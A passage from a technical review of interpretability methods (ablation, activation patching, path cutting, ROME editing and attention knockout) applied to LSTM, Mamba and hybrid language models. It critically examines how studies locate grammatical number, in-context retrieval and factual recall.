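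The result of an ablation also depends on the replacement value. Suppose a unit's cell sits at −1.5 after a singular subject and near 0 after a plural one. Setting it to zero then gives it roughly its plural value, so only singular sentences fail. Setting it to the mean, −0.75, weakens the signal in singular sentences and adds a false one in plural sentences. If the value is resampled from a random sentence, that sentence's subject has the same grammatical number half the time, which dilutes the average effect. A sustained ablation can use one average for the whole sentence, which freezes the unit, or a separate average for each position, which preserves its usual rise and fall. Values resampled over several positions should come from a sentence with the same structure, or the unit will change at the wrong word.

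An attention layer can be ablated partly or completely. *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs* (2026) describes an ablation that zeroes a layer's query and key weights. This makes all attention scores equal, so the layer outputs an average over the earlier tokens. The layer can no longer select a token, but its output keeps some of the tokens' content. Zeroing the layer's output removes both the selection and the content.

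### Two units for grammatical number

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019) reported an early ablation study of a recurrent language model in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*. They used an existing LSTM with two layers of 650 units, trained on Wikipedia, and fixed each unit's activation to zero, one unit at a time. They tested whether the network gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the wrong one, so guessing scores 50%.

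Removing unit 776, in the second layer, lowered accuracy from 92.0% to 48.0% on sentences like "the boys near the car greet", where a singular noun comes between a plural subject and its verb. Removing unit 988, in the same layer, lowered accuracy from 87.2% to 54.2% on sentences with the numbers reversed, like "the boy near the cars greets". Neither unit mattered for subjects of the other number, and no other unit consistently brought accuracy on these sentences down to around chance. No single ablation did much damage when the verb directly followed the subject or when only one or two adverbs came between them. On a test set of natural sentences, removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 93.9% to 75.3%, while removing unit 988 had no comparable effect.

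The split between singular and plural probably reflects the choice of zero as the replacement value. Recordings of the cells suggest that each unit stores a strong value for one grammatical number and mostly keeps its input gate shut for the other, so zero would be close to the unit's value for the other number. In sentences like "the boys near Pat greet", removing unit 776 lowered accuracy from 68.9% to 39.9%, which is below chance, so the network now favored the singular verb more often than the plural.

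Lakretz and colleagues inferred that the network stores number in these two units over long distances and in a more distributed code over short distances. As further evidence for the short-range code, a classifier could decode the subject's number from the rest of the network for several words, but after the second noun its output matched that noun's number instead. Removing ten short-range units together also hurt performance on the easy sentences more than 1,000 random removals of ten units did.

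The collapse doesn't by itself show that units 776 and 988 store the number. Lakretz and colleagues found a counterexample in the same study, a group of "syntax units" whose activity predicts how deeply a word is nested in the sentence. Removing this group impaired agreement in most of the sentence types tested that had an intervening noun, although nothing suggests that these units hold the subject's number. One of them, unit 1150, is active from the subject to the verb, and its weights push the number units' forget gates towards 1 and their input gates towards 0, so it seems to control when the number units hold their contents.

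The case for storage in units 776 and 988 therefore rests mostly on the other measurements. Their cells hold a stable value across the intervening noun, the subject's number remains decodable from them, and their output weights separate singular from plural verbs. Together with the ablations, this is fairly strong evidence. The missing experiment is to overwrite the cell mid-sentence with its value from a sentence whose subject has the other number, and see whether the verb changes to match. The key findings held in models retrained with other random seeds and settings, but they concern one type of LSTM and one grammatical task.

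### Heads that gather and aggregate

By 2025, ablations were mainly used to find which parts of a model perform in-context retrieval, which means finding and reproducing something stated earlier in the prompt. Recurrent models are weaker at this than transformers. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (Bick, Xing and Gu, 2025) traces the difference to a few heads, the parallel units within an attention or Mamba-2 layer. In its account, a gather head condenses each segment of the prompt, such as one option in a multiple-choice question, into the segment's last token. An aggregate head in a later layer reads these summaries and passes on the relevant one.

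They cut away the upper layers of Llama-3.1-8B, a transformer, and zeroed all but one head in each of the last two remaining layers. The pruned model scored 66.3% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Removing either of the two heads lowered the MMLU score to about 25%, which is chance, while the score on tasks that mainly test knowledge stayed at 39%.

However, pruning had already removed most of the alternatives. The complete model's retrieval accuracy was 85.6% when the prompt contained a dictionary of 20 key-value pairs. It fell to 76% without the gather head and to 62% without the aggregate head. Both heads matter in the complete model, but it can often retrieve the value with either one removed.

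In complete models, Bick and colleagues ranked heads by how much removing each one hurt dictionary retrieval, then disabled the highest-ranked heads. The scores below are percentages, measured with no heads disabled and with 30 disabled. SWDE tests whether a model can extract facts from web pages.

| Model | MMLU | SWDE | Knowledge tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (transformer) | 68.1 → 38.7 | 90.8 → 74.0 | 68.5 → 64.4 |
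| Llamba-8B (Mamba-2) | 60.7 → 58.1 | 20.0 → 18.1 | 69.1 → 68.2 |
| Llamba-3B (Mamba-2) | 52.5 → 41.2 | 21.3 → 18.1 | 63.8 → 62.6 |
| Zamba2-7B (hybrid) | 65.1 → 54.0 | 91.7 → 43.7 | 70.6 → 67.3 |

Bick and colleagues conclude from Llamba-8B's slow decline that recurrent models spread aggregation over many weak, overlapping heads. This is plausible for MMLU, where the model had plenty of accuracy to lose, but less convincing for SWDE, where the intact model scored only 20%. Llamba-3B also doesn't fit the pattern, since it lost ten points on MMLU after the first ten heads were removed and hardly any after that. Ranking heads by removing them one at a time can also miss heads that do the same job.

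In Zamba2-7B, which has a few attention layers among many Mamba-2 layers, Bick and colleagues also disabled nine attention heads chosen for their importance to MMLU. They zeroed only the last row of each head's attention matrix, so the ablation applied only at the token where the model gives its answer. MMLU accuracy fell from 64.3% to 34.9%, while scores on knowledge tasks stayed at about 70%. When they chose heads by the dictionary ranking instead, they had to disable 50 to reach a similar MMLU score (37.7%), so heads that matter for one retrieval task aren't necessarily the ones that matter most for another.

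Because of the one-step design, the experiment shows specifically that the attention heads must attend to the prompt when the model answers, whatever they did before. It can't show what the recurrent layers contribute, because all of them stayed in place.

### Removing attention from hybrids

Michalak and Abreu (2025), in *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval*, make a much stronger claim, that retrieval in hybrids depends exclusively on attention. They tested RecurrentGemma-2B and 9B, which have two recurrent layers for each attention layer, and Jamba-Mini-1.6, a hybrid of Mamba and attention with 51 billion parameters. The models had to find one sentence about San Francisco in up to 4,096 tokens of unrelated essays. In each attention layer, Michalak and Abreu kept the heads with the most concentrated attention and set the output of the others to zero.

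All three models scored 0% on retrieval with no attention heads left. Repeating the context and question in the prompt, which can help purely recurrent models, didn't restore it. The paper is inconsistent about Jamba, reporting near-perfect retrieval with five of its 32 heads per layer in one passage and a collapse at six in another. On MMLU, Jamba lost about 6 points with five heads per layer and about 42 with none.

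By default, the experimenters removed heads only while the model generated its answer, so attention worked normally while it read the prompt. When they removed heads during both stages, Jamba's results were almost the same, but RecurrentGemma-2B fell to about 20% even with light removal. They also blocked all attention in RecurrentGemma-2B while it read the prompt and restored it for the answer. The model then scored 68.8%, compared with 50.3% without intervention, which is hard to reconcile with the damage from light removal in both stages. Michalak and Abreu suggest that removing heads during reading corrupts the stored keys and values, but blocking all attention should corrupt them too.

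Blocking attention only to the target sentence, and only during generation, gave 3.7%. This supports the claim that these models find the sentence through attention when answering, which is narrower than the original claim.

To show that retrieval happens exclusively in the attention layers, Michalak and Abreu would also have needed to remove the recurrent layers and keep attention, which they didn't do. Their result is equally compatible with recurrent layers that do nothing for retrieval and with recurrent layers that prepare something attention needs. They also suggest that only the attention layers learn retrieval during training, but ablating a trained model can't establish that.

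### Removing the recurrent layers

In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) removed each type of layer in turn from Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 18 Gated DeltaNet layers and 6 attention layers. The model's MMLU accuracy fell from 48.9% to 25.0% without the Gated DeltaNet layers and to 21.4% without the attention layers. MMLU questions have four options, so both scores are at or below the chance level of 25%. Removing the same number of randomly chosen layers gave almost the same average accuracy over five benchmarks, so these scores show little except that the model had stopped working.

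Perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts ordinary text, still differed between the two removals. In Qwen, it rose from 7.6 to 268,337 without the Gated DeltaNet layers and to 625 without the attention layers. But the first removal took out 18 layers and the second only 6, and both also took out each layer's feed-forward network. Falcon-H1-0.5B allows a fairer comparison because each of its 36 blocks has a Mamba-2 path and an attention path side by side. Its perplexity rose from 5.6 to 295 without Mamba-2 and to 17.7 without attention. The recurrent path seems to matter more for predicting ordinary text in this model, though the texts were short and didn't specifically test retrieval.

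Removing Qwen's six attention layers raised its perplexity more than removing six random layers did, if the one random trial that removed the first layer is excluded. That trial had a perplexity of 204,370, while the other four averaged about 350. Those four are the better comparison because the first layer isn't an attention layer. Borobia and colleagues note that removing the attention layers is about 66 times milder than removing random ones, but that figure uses the average of all five trials, which was 41,154.

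Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, tested retrieval directly in Qwen3.5-9B, where each group of three Gated DeltaNet layers comes before one attention layer. Their prompts contained a dictionary of eight pairs, such as "mango=wood", and asked for one of the values. They zeroed the output of the recurrent operation in one group at a time, at every token, and left all attention layers and feed-forward networks intact. Removing the first group reduced accuracy from 1.00 to 0.01, and removing only the first layer reduced it to 0.05. Retrieval in this hybrid therefore depends on recurrent layers as well as attention, which contradicts "exclusively" as a general statement about hybrids, though RecurrentGemma and Jamba might behave differently.

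It would be natural to conclude that the first group stores the dictionary. Zeng and colleagues tested what it contributes by replacing the whole group with a fixed linear map, which they fitted to its inputs and outputs. The map processes each token separately and has no memory at all, yet retrieval accuracy returned to 1.00. What retrieval needed from these layers was a simple re-encoding of each token, in a form the later layers could use. The collapse was real, but it said nothing about memory. (The original layers do other work as well, since perplexity rose from 10.6 to 44.7 with the linear map.)

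The fifth group, directly before the attention layer that looks up the answer, showed the opposite pattern. Removing it cut the next layer's attention to the correct dictionary entry from 0.83 to 0.06 and halved the model's preference for the right answer over an alternative. Accuracy stayed at 1.00 because later attention layers made up for the loss, so a researcher who looked only at accuracy would have dismissed the group.

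Zeng and colleagues then took the group's last-token output from a prompt with the same dictionary but a different question, and inserted it into the original run. The model answered the other question in 99% of cases. Inserting the three layers' recurrent states just before the last token had the same effect. These states therefore carry the information about which key to look up, and the model uses that information even though it can answer questions without this group.

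The effect of removal also varies between models. Removing the corresponding group lowered accuracy to 0.13 in Qwen3.5-0.8B and to 0.00 in Granite-4.0-H-1B, a hybrid with Mamba-2 layers. When Zeng and colleagues removed all the groups with this function from Qwen3.5-27B, accuracy stayed at 1.00.

### Could the other layers have learned the task?

If removing attention destroys retrieval and the recurrent layers don't take over, those layers may be unable to retrieve, or they may never have had to learn to because attention already did it. Only experiments on training can distinguish these possibilities.

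Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Competing Learning in Hybrid Architectures*, trained small hybrid models with two Kimi Delta Attention layers and two attention layers to repeat five digits after a gap of 64 or 8,192 spaces. They scored each layer with a one-step resample ablation. At the answer position, they replaced the layer's output with its output for a prompt containing a different digit, and measured how much the model's preference for the correct digit fell. In ordinary training, the recurrent layers came to dominate retrieval. When Shen and colleagues froze those layers' weights partway through training, the attention layers' scores immediately rose sharply.

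When the freeze began before about step 125, attention kept its lead after unfreezing, but when it began later, the recurrent layers took over retrieval again. A larger share of long gaps in the training data also shifted retrieval towards attention. The proposed explanation is that the layers that learn retrieval first reduce the prediction error, which leaves the others with little to learn from.

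An ablation of the ordinary model would therefore probably have suggested that attention contributes little to retrieval. It would have been wrong to conclude that attention can't learn retrieval, and concluding that Jamba's recurrent layers can't learn it involves the same gap in logic. The effect also seems to matter at larger scales, although the largest models in the study had only 1 billion parameters. Freezing the recurrent layers for roughly the first tenth of training raised the 1B model's score on RULER, a set of long-context tests, from 32.8% to 36.0%.

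Models without attention provide the most direct evidence of what recurrent layers can learn. Hatamizadeh and colleagues trained 1.3-billion-parameter models and tested them on six tasks that require recalling details from a text. A purely recurrent Gated DeltaNet averaged 28.1%, while a hybrid version with sliding-window attention averaged 39.1%. Recurrent layers can therefore learn some retrieval when the model has no attention, though attention still helps.

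A layer-replacement experiment by Bick, Xing and Gu (2025) is open to the same objection. They trained each Mamba-2 layer of a Llamba model separately to imitate the corresponding layer of Llama-3.1-8B. The assembled model scored 33% on MMLU. Restoring Llama's original layer 17 raised the score to 50%, and restoring just one attention head in that layer raised it to 44%. They take this as evidence that individual SSM layers struggle to aggregate. But the released Llamba-8B, which has the same architecture and no attention, scores 60.7%. Much of the shortfall must therefore come from training the layers in isolation.

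Ablation results can still predict what happens in training. Bick, Xing and Gu (2026), in *Retrieval-Aware Distillation for Transformer-SSM Hybrids*, ranked a transformer's attention heads by ablation on a synthetic retrieval task, kept the top 2% and trained recurrent heads to replace the rest. A 1-billion-parameter hybrid with 10 attention heads recovered over 95% of the original's performance on retrieval-heavy tasks. They could also shrink its recurrent state eightfold with limited loss, and suggest that large states in other models often compensate for missing retrieval.

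## Locating factual recall in Mamba by patching single components

Factual recall differs from the retrieval tasks above because the answer isn't in the prompt. "Michael Jordan professionally played" doesn't contain the word "basketball," so the model has to get the answer from its weights. In transformers, Meng and colleagues traced recall to feed-forward layers (MLPs) in the lower and middle part of the network, acting at the last token of the subject's name. Mamba has no MLPs, so Sharma and colleagues asked whether its recall has a definite location. They studied Mamba-2.8b, which has 64 layers, and compared it with Pythia-2.8b, a transformer of the same size with 32 layers.

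### The prompts and the patched quantities

They sampled 400 facts from six relations, such as a country's capital, a person's occupation and a company's headquarters. For each fact, they created the corrupted prompt by replacing the subject with a random one from the same relation that had a different answer. Swapping the subject keeps the activations more natural than Meng and colleagues' earlier method of adding noise to its name.

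The first patches restored the residual stream after one layer at one token. The others restored one of three quantities inside the layer: the result $s$ of the convolution and recurrence, the gate $g$, or the layer's output $o = W_o(s \odot g)$. None of these patches directly replaces the recurrent state. If a researcher restores $s$ at "Jordan" in layer 20, that layer still carries the state for Pelé forward to "professionally", and only the layers above carry the change to later tokens. The experiments therefore locate computations at particular tokens.

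The residual stream is easy to misidentify in Mamba. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, notes that a Mamba block returns its output and the residual stream separately, and that the returned stream doesn't yet include that output. Anyone who stores the returned stream as the stream after the block is therefore storing the stream from one block too early. Jiang measured a relative difference between the returned stream and the actual stream after the block of 0.31 in the middle of the network and over 0.90 at either end, so this mistake would distort the first and last layers most.

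For $s$, $g$ and $o$, Sharma and colleagues restored ten neighbouring layers at once because each layer contributes little, so restoring a single one hardly changes the answer. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) gives the same reason for its own experiments. In Pythia, restoring one layer's MLP or attention output produced almost no visible pattern.

Windows make the location less precise. A score plotted at layer 20 measures the effect of patching all the layers from about 15 to 25 together. It isn't the sum of ten separate effects, because the clean run computed the upper layers' outputs from the lower layers' clean outputs. Ten layers are also less than a sixth of Mamba-2.8b but almost a third of Pythia-2.8b, so the same window covers a much larger share of the transformer.

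### Why the last token must show a late effect

Patching the residual stream had strong effects at the subject's last token in the early and middle layers (the early site) and at the prompt's last token in the later layers (the late site). Sharma and colleagues call the late effect natural because a clean state there restores most of the clean run's computation.

The architecture fixes both ends of the curve at the last token. The model computes its prediction from the residual stream at that token after the top layer, so restoring the stream there restores the clean prediction and gives an indirect effect of exactly 1. At the bottom, patching changes nothing because the last token is "played" in both prompts and has the same embedding. The score must therefore go from 0 to 1 somewhere between the two, even in an untrained network, as long as its predictions for the two prompts differ.

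When patching the subject's last token, the score must be 0 at the top layer, because that layer's output there can't affect any later prediction. The score at the embedding depends on the names. If both subjects are single tokens, their embeddings are the only difference between the prompts, so restoring that embedding gives a score of 1. For "Eiffel Tower", restoring only the embedding of "Tower" would probably recover much less. In that case, a strong effect in the middle layers means that the representation at this token includes information from the rest of the name.

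In Mamba-2.8b, patching the residual stream at the subject's last token had strong effects up to about layer 46 and negligible ones after that, while the score at the prompt's last token jumped to 1 after layer 46. The model seems to move the relevant information from the subject to the end of the prompt within a few layers. Sharma and colleagues found that this division between layers was sharper in Mamba than in Pythia.

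Recovering "basketball" by patching the early site doesn't show that the fact itself is there. The patch restores the whole residual stream at "Jordan", including everything the model has computed about who the subject is. If the stream contained only his identity, and the model retrieved his sport later at "played", the patch would still bring back "basketball".

Sharma and colleagues also tested how easily the answer can be read from the subject's representation. They replaced the rest of the model's computation with a linear map for each relation, estimated from five examples. These maps gave the right answer for more than half of the facts in 10 of 26 relations, compared with 11 in Pythia. They did poorly on relations with many possible answers. This modestly supports the idea that the subject's representation already contains some facts in a simple form, but a linear map might also learn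 to associate subjects' identities with a small set of answers.

### Which components matter at each site

The patches to single components gave this pattern, averaged over the 400 facts:

| Restored quantity | Subject's last token, early-middle layers | Prompt's last token, later layers |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba layer output $o$ | Strong effect | Strong effect |
| Mamba recurrence output $s$ | Little effect | Strong effect |
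| Mamba gate $g$ | Very weak effect | Weaker still |
| Pythia MLP output | Clear effect | Little effect |

Like attention in transformers, the recurrence's output has its main effect at the late site. This similarity is also partly guaranteed. The last token is the same in both prompts, and the gate there depends only on that token's residual stream, so the first difference between the two runs at the last token must arrive through the convolution or the recurrence, and therefore through $s$. Restoring $s$ at the last token in every layer would give a score of exactly 1. However, the strong effect from only ten layers is informative, because the model could have spread the transfer over all 64.

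The two architectures seem to differ at the early site. Pythia's MLPs matter there but not at the late site, while no component of Mamba has a strong effect only at the early site. For Sharma and colleagues, this raised the question of which of Mamba's parameters retrieve the fact.

A simpler explanation is that the layer multiplies $s$ by $g$, and restoring one factor at a time understates both. If asterisks mark the corrupted run, the difference that a full restoration makes within one layer is

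$$s \odot g - s^* \odot g^* = (s - s^*)\odot g^* + s^* \odot (g - g^*) + (s - s^*)\odot(g - g^*).$$

Restoring $s$ alone recovers the first term, and restoring $g$ alone recovers the second. The third term appears only when both are restored. Suppose an entry of $s$ and the matching entry of $g$ are both 2 in the clean run and 1 in the corrupted run. Their product falls from 4 to 1, and restoring either factor alone raises it to 2, which closes a third of the gap. A transformer doesn't multiply its attention output by its MLP output, so single-component patching can separate the effects of those two more clearly.

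### Cutting the paths from a restored token

Sharma and colleagues adapted a test from Meng and colleagues to find out which components carry the early effect. As before, they restored the clean residual stream at one token after one layer, but they also held one component at its corrupted value at that token in the layers above. If this removes most of the effect of restoring the stream, the effect depended on that component responding to the clean information.

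Holding $o$ at its corrupted value also cuts off $s$ and $g$, because both reach the residual stream only through $o$. The layers can still compute clean-looking values of $s$ and $g$, but those values go unused. Cutting $o$ should therefore normally do the most damage, so finding that it does isn't separate evidence that $W_o$ is important.

At the subject's last token, cutting any of the three significantly reduced the effect when the restored layer was below about layer 27 or 28. Cutting $o$ did the most damage, followed by $g$ and then $s$. Although restoring $s$ or $g$ alone had done little at the early site, cutting either one made restoring the stream there much less effective. Both components seem to be needed and neither is enough alone, as one would expect because the two are multiplied together.

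Cutting $s$ at "Jordan" blocks only what the recurrence outputs at that token. The restored stream there still enters the convolution and recurrence of every higher layer, so it changes the states used at later tokens. If cutting the components matters much more below layer 28 than above it, the model has probably finished most of its processing of the subject by that layer. The result would then stay at "Jordan" until the layers around 46 move it to the end of the prompt.

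The depth of that boundary is uncertain because the replacement values come from the run on Pelé and may push the answer towards "soccer". When the stream is restored at layer 10, up to 54 later layers can still add corrupted outputs to it, compared with at most 24 when it is restored at layer 40. This difference alone could explain some of the decline in damage with depth.

At the prompt's last token, cutting $o$ or $s$ significantly reduced the effect in layers 47 to 50. Only the last token's stream is clean in this run, while all the earlier tokens still contain information about Pelé. Cutting $s$ therefore blocks only the changes that the restored last token itself causes, by altering what the layer writes there and how it reads the state. This means the test doesn't measure whether information about the subject travels through the recurrence to the end of the prompt. The earlier patch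 is better evidence for that transfer because it inserted values of $s$ that the model had computed from the clean subject. Sharma and colleagues also blocked a token's contribution to later tokens, and the results suggest that the transfer happens in layers 43 to 48.

### Can subtraction isolate the output matrix?

In an appendix, Sharma and colleagues tried to separate the role of $W_o$ from those of its inputs by subtracting the indirect effects of $s$ and $g$ from that of $o$. (The main text mentions subtracting only the gate's effect.) The late effect cancelled out, but a clear effect remained at the early site, so they concluded that $W_o$ has an important role in recall there.

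The subtraction can't support this conclusion. The matrix $W_o$ is the same in the clean and corrupted runs, so if a researcher restores both $s$ and $g$ in a layer, the layer's output is exactly the clean $o$. The calculation therefore compares restoring both inputs together with the sum of restoring each alone:

$$\text{IE}_o - \text{IE}_s - \text{IE}_g = \text{IE}_{s \text{ and } g} - \text{IE}_s - \text{IE}_g .$$

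A positive remainder means that the two inputs have a larger effect together than the sum of their separate scores. In the invented example with 2s and 1s, the full restoration gains 3 and the separate ones gain 1 each, leaving a remainder of 1 before $W_o$ is applied. Even without the multiplication, the scores might not add up, because they measure the final probability, and two changes that each have little effect alone can together shift the model towards another answer.

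The remainder is still a useful measure of joint action. It agrees with the path-cutting result that the early site needs both $s$ and $g$. Testing the contribution of $W_o$ would require changing the matrix itself.

### Editing the weights as a check

Sharma and colleagues did change the matrices, using ROME (rank-one model editing), a method that Meng and colleagues developed for transformers. ROME treats a weight matrix $W$ as a memory that returns a value $Wk$ for each key $k$. To make a model complete "Emmanuel Macron is the President of" with "England", it takes the matrix's input at the subject's last token as the key $k_*$. It then uses gradient descent to find an output $v_*$ that makes the model answer "England", while trying to leave unrelated answers alone. The last step adds a matrix of rank one:

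$$\Delta = \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{(C^{-1}k_*)^\top k_*}$$

Here $C$ summarises which keys the matrix usually receives. Multiplying out gives $(W + \Delta)k_* = v_*$, so the key now produces the new value. Weighting by $C^{-1}$ keeps the average change for ordinary keys small.

They tested single-layer edits to three matrices. $W_a$ feeds the convolution and recurrence, $W_g$ produces the gate, and $W_o$ produces the layer's output. The test set was the first 2,000 items of CounterFact, a collection of false facts to insert. Each edit received three scores:

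- Efficacy is the share of edits after which the new answer is more probable than the old one. The new answer doesn't have to be the model's first choice.
- Generalisation applies the same comparison to paraphrases of the prompt.
- Specificity is the share of prompts about similar subjects for which the true answer stays more probable than the inserted one.

The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three scores, so one low score reduces it more than it would reduce an ordinary mean. For example, scores of 1.0, 0.2 and 0.8 have an ordinary mean of 0.67 but a harmonic mean of 0.41.

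ROME achieved high overall scores when editing any of the three matrices over a range of early and middle layers. Edits to $W_o$ gave the best results. Edits to $W_a$ in early layers generalised poorly to paraphrases, though on their project page Sharma and colleagues name specificity as the problem. For edits to $W_g$, efficacy and generalisation dropped suddenly in some middle layers. For both $W_g$ and $W_o$, the overall score and generalisation fell after about layer 43.

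That last result fits the patching experiments well. An edit to $W_g$ or $W_o$ that acts at the subject's last token can affect later tokens only through the layers above. If the model moves the information to the end of the prompt before the edited layer, the edit comes too late. But this explains when an inserted fact can still be used, and it would hold wherever the original fact was stored.

Restoring the gate had very little effect, yet editing $W_g$ could replace facts. A patch can only set the gate to the value it has for another subject, whereas ROME can search for any gate values that produce "England", including values that no ordinary prompt would produce. Mamba-2.8b's gate has 5,120 entries per token, each scaling one entry of $s$, and the layer's output has only 2,560. An optimised gate can therefore probably change the output a lot, even if the gate normally contributes little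 to recall.

The success of editing $W_o$ can also be explained simply by the fact that an edit there can write almost any vector directly into the residual stream. An edit to $W_g$ has to act through a nonlinearity and the product with $s$, and an edit to $W_a$ also has to pass through the convolution and recurrence. $W_o$ would therefore be the easiest place to insert a fact even if all three matrices had contributed equally to storing the original.

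### Why patching results need not predict edits

Transformers have the same mismatch. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) compared tracing and editing on 652 facts that GPT-J, a transformer with 6 billion parameters, completes correctly. For each fact and layer, they measured how much of the answer's probability returned when they restored the MLP outputs of five neighbouring layers, and how well a ROME edit in that layer inserted a false answer. At layer 6, where ROME edits GPT-J by default, the correlation between the two measures was −0.13. The choice of edited layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

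ROME's high success rate partly explains this. Its average score was above 96% in every tested layer except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to predict. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2 percentage points. The gain was only about 3 points even when the edit, like tracing, had to recover the true answer from a noisy subject name.

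They suggest that tracing measures where the model's representations carry a fact on a given prompt, while editing measures where a change can override that fact. Because the residual stream accumulates information over many layers, one layer may be able to override what several others have written. Their hypothesis is that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do."

*Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (Wang and Veitch, 2025) gives a more direct reason to doubt edits as a check. Wang and Veitch edited attention heads in Alpaca-7B, a transformer with 1,024 heads, to make its answers more truthful. Probes had identified 16 heads as the place where the model represents truthfulness. Adding a fixed direction to each head's output worked much better on these heads than on random sets of 16. When Wang and Veitch instead optimised the edit for its effect on the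 answers, the random sets often did just as well. They then tried 24 random heads one at a time and found 5 that each worked about as well alone as training the whole model for truthfulness.

ROME also optimises its edits, so its success in Mamba's gate matrix $W_g$ and in $W_o$ is weak evidence that either matrix stores facts. The editing results do show that changing one matrix in Mamba can override a fact with reasonable generalisation and specificity. Sharma and colleagues cite Hase and colleagues' finding as a reason for testing edits separately from patching. However, they support localisation by comparing averages across layers, and two averages can follow the same trend even if the edits don't work best in the layers where patching has the largest effect for a particular fact.

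### Later evidence from Mamba-2, hybrids and other models

The split into an early and a late site is better supported than any claim about a particular component. In *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow*, Endy, Grosbard and colleagues (2025) used a different intervention, blocking the flow of information from the subject to the last token in late-middle layers. This clearly lowered the probability of the right answer in all three models they tested, Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Falcon-Mamba.

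Sharma and colleagues speculate that the early site results from processing text from left to right. A model can first identify the subject at the end of its name, so any architecture that processes text in this order might do its recall there. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* also reports an early site at the subject's last token, with MLPs accounting for most of the effect, in models that learn to fill in hidden words and don't have to generate text from left to right. Processing order therefore can't be the whole explanation. The peak was weaker in these models, even after accounting for the models' confidence, so processing order may still make recall more concentrated.

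Component-level results from the first Mamba may not carry over to Mamba-2. In *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, Wang, Tse and Zhu looked for function vectors, activations that encode a task the model has picked up from examples in its prompt. They found these vectors mainly in self-attention and Mamba layers, and speculated that Mamba-2 uses a different mechanism.

Jiang and Zhang also found a difference in how the models handle the start-of-text token. In the first Mamba, removing the channels that responded most selectively to this token hurt the predictions right after it far more than removing random channels did. In Mamba-2, they selected two sets of heads by different criteria, and the sets shared only 13 of 254 heads. Removing the second set did at least as much damage as removing the first. Someone who tested only one of these sets would have found a strong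 causal effect and could easily have mistaken that set for the mechanism's only location. This experiment wasn't about facts, but *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) reports redundancy in transformers' factual recall.

Much of the recent patching work on these architectures concerns information in the prompt. In *What Attention Recalls and Recurrence Controls in Hybrid Language Models* (2026), a hybrid reads a text and then answers a question with either its attention cache or its recurrent state reset. The paper concludes that the recurrent state doesn't work as a memory for looking up particular items. This doesn't settle where a hybrid stores facts it learned in training, since the weights of both its attention and recurrent layers could help store them.

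*Beyond State Capacity* (2026) tests Mamba's retrieval from prompts that begin with the question, patching components in both directions between minimally different prompts. The same design would help with factual recall, where Sharma and colleagues restored single components only in the corrupted run. Corrupting $s$ and $g$ separately in the clean run, then restoring both together in the corrupted run, would directly test whether recall at the subject's last token depends on their product.

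## Blocking the flow of information from one token to another

Patching can show that the subject's last token matters in one range of layers and the prompt's last token in another, but not how information travels between them. Knockout tests a particular route by blocking one token's contribution to another within chosen layers, keeping the prompt unchanged, and checking whether the right answer becomes less likely. In a transformer's attention head, a single number scales one token's contribution to another. A Mamba layer has a similar number, but setting it to zero leaves a second route open.

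### Removing one attention entry

An attention head scores every earlier token, and softmax turns the scores into weights that add up to 1. The head then outputs the weighted average of the tokens' values. *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) stops token $q$ from reading token $k$ by setting $q$'s score for $k$ to minus infinity in every head of a layer, which makes the weight zero. Softmax shares the lost weight among the remaining tokens. If the weights were 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, blocking the first token raises the others to 0.75 and 0.25, so they contribute more to the head's output.

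Geva and colleagues tested GPT-2 and GPT-J on about 1,200 factual prompts each, such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models complete with "Apple". Blocking the last token's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the right answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the relation tokens ("is owned") lowered it by 35% to 45%, and the effect was largest in earlier layers. They concluded that the last token first collects the relation and then uses it to extract the matching attribute from the subject's representation.

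Blocking a single layer often isn't enough, because the same information may already have passed between the two tokens in an earlier layer. Geva and colleagues therefore blocked nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2, which has 48 layers, and five in GPT-J, which has 28. Attention is the only operation in a transformer that moves information between tokens, so blocking it prevents any direct transfer between the two tokens within those layers.

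### The corresponding entry in a state-space layer

Ali, Zimerman and Wolf (2024), in *The Hidden Attention of Mamba Models*, derived a counterpart for Mamba from the unrolled recurrence, in which the state is a weighted sum of what each token wrote. Let $x_k$ again be the convolution's output at token $k$ in one channel. Reading the state with $C_q$ and adding the term that bypasses it gives

$$s_q = \sum_{k \le q} M_{q,k}\, x_k + D\,x_q, \qquad M_{q,k} = C_q \cdot \Big(\big(\textstyle\prod_{i=k+1}^{q} \bar A_i\big) \odot \bar B_k\Big).$$

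The number $M_{q,k}$ acts like an attention weight. It combines how strongly token $k$ writes to the state, how much of that remains at token $q$, and how strongly token $q$ reads it. Each channel has its own matrix of these numbers, so one layer of Mamba-2.8b has 5,120 matrices.

None of the factors depends on the layer's own state, so subtracting $M_{q,k}x_k$ removes exactly what token $k$'s write contributed to token $q$. Suppose the state holds one number, $\bar A = 0.5$ at every token, and $\bar B = C = 1$. If three tokens have $x$ values of 4, 2 and 1, each contributes 1 to the read-out at the third token. Subtracting the first token's term lowers the total from 3 to 2. There is no softmax, so the other two contributions stay the same. (Mamba-2 normalises the gated result before its output matrix, so removing one term there does rescale the others.)

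This subtraction removes what token $k$ wrote to the state but leaves its effect on older content. Token $k$'s step size determines $\bar A_k$, which is a factor in the weight of every earlier token. If $\bar A_k$ is 0.05, token $k$ erased 95% of the older content, and subtracting the write doesn't restore it. The output at $q$ therefore differs from what the layer would have computed if token $k$ had been an uninformative word.

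### How a blocked token still gets through

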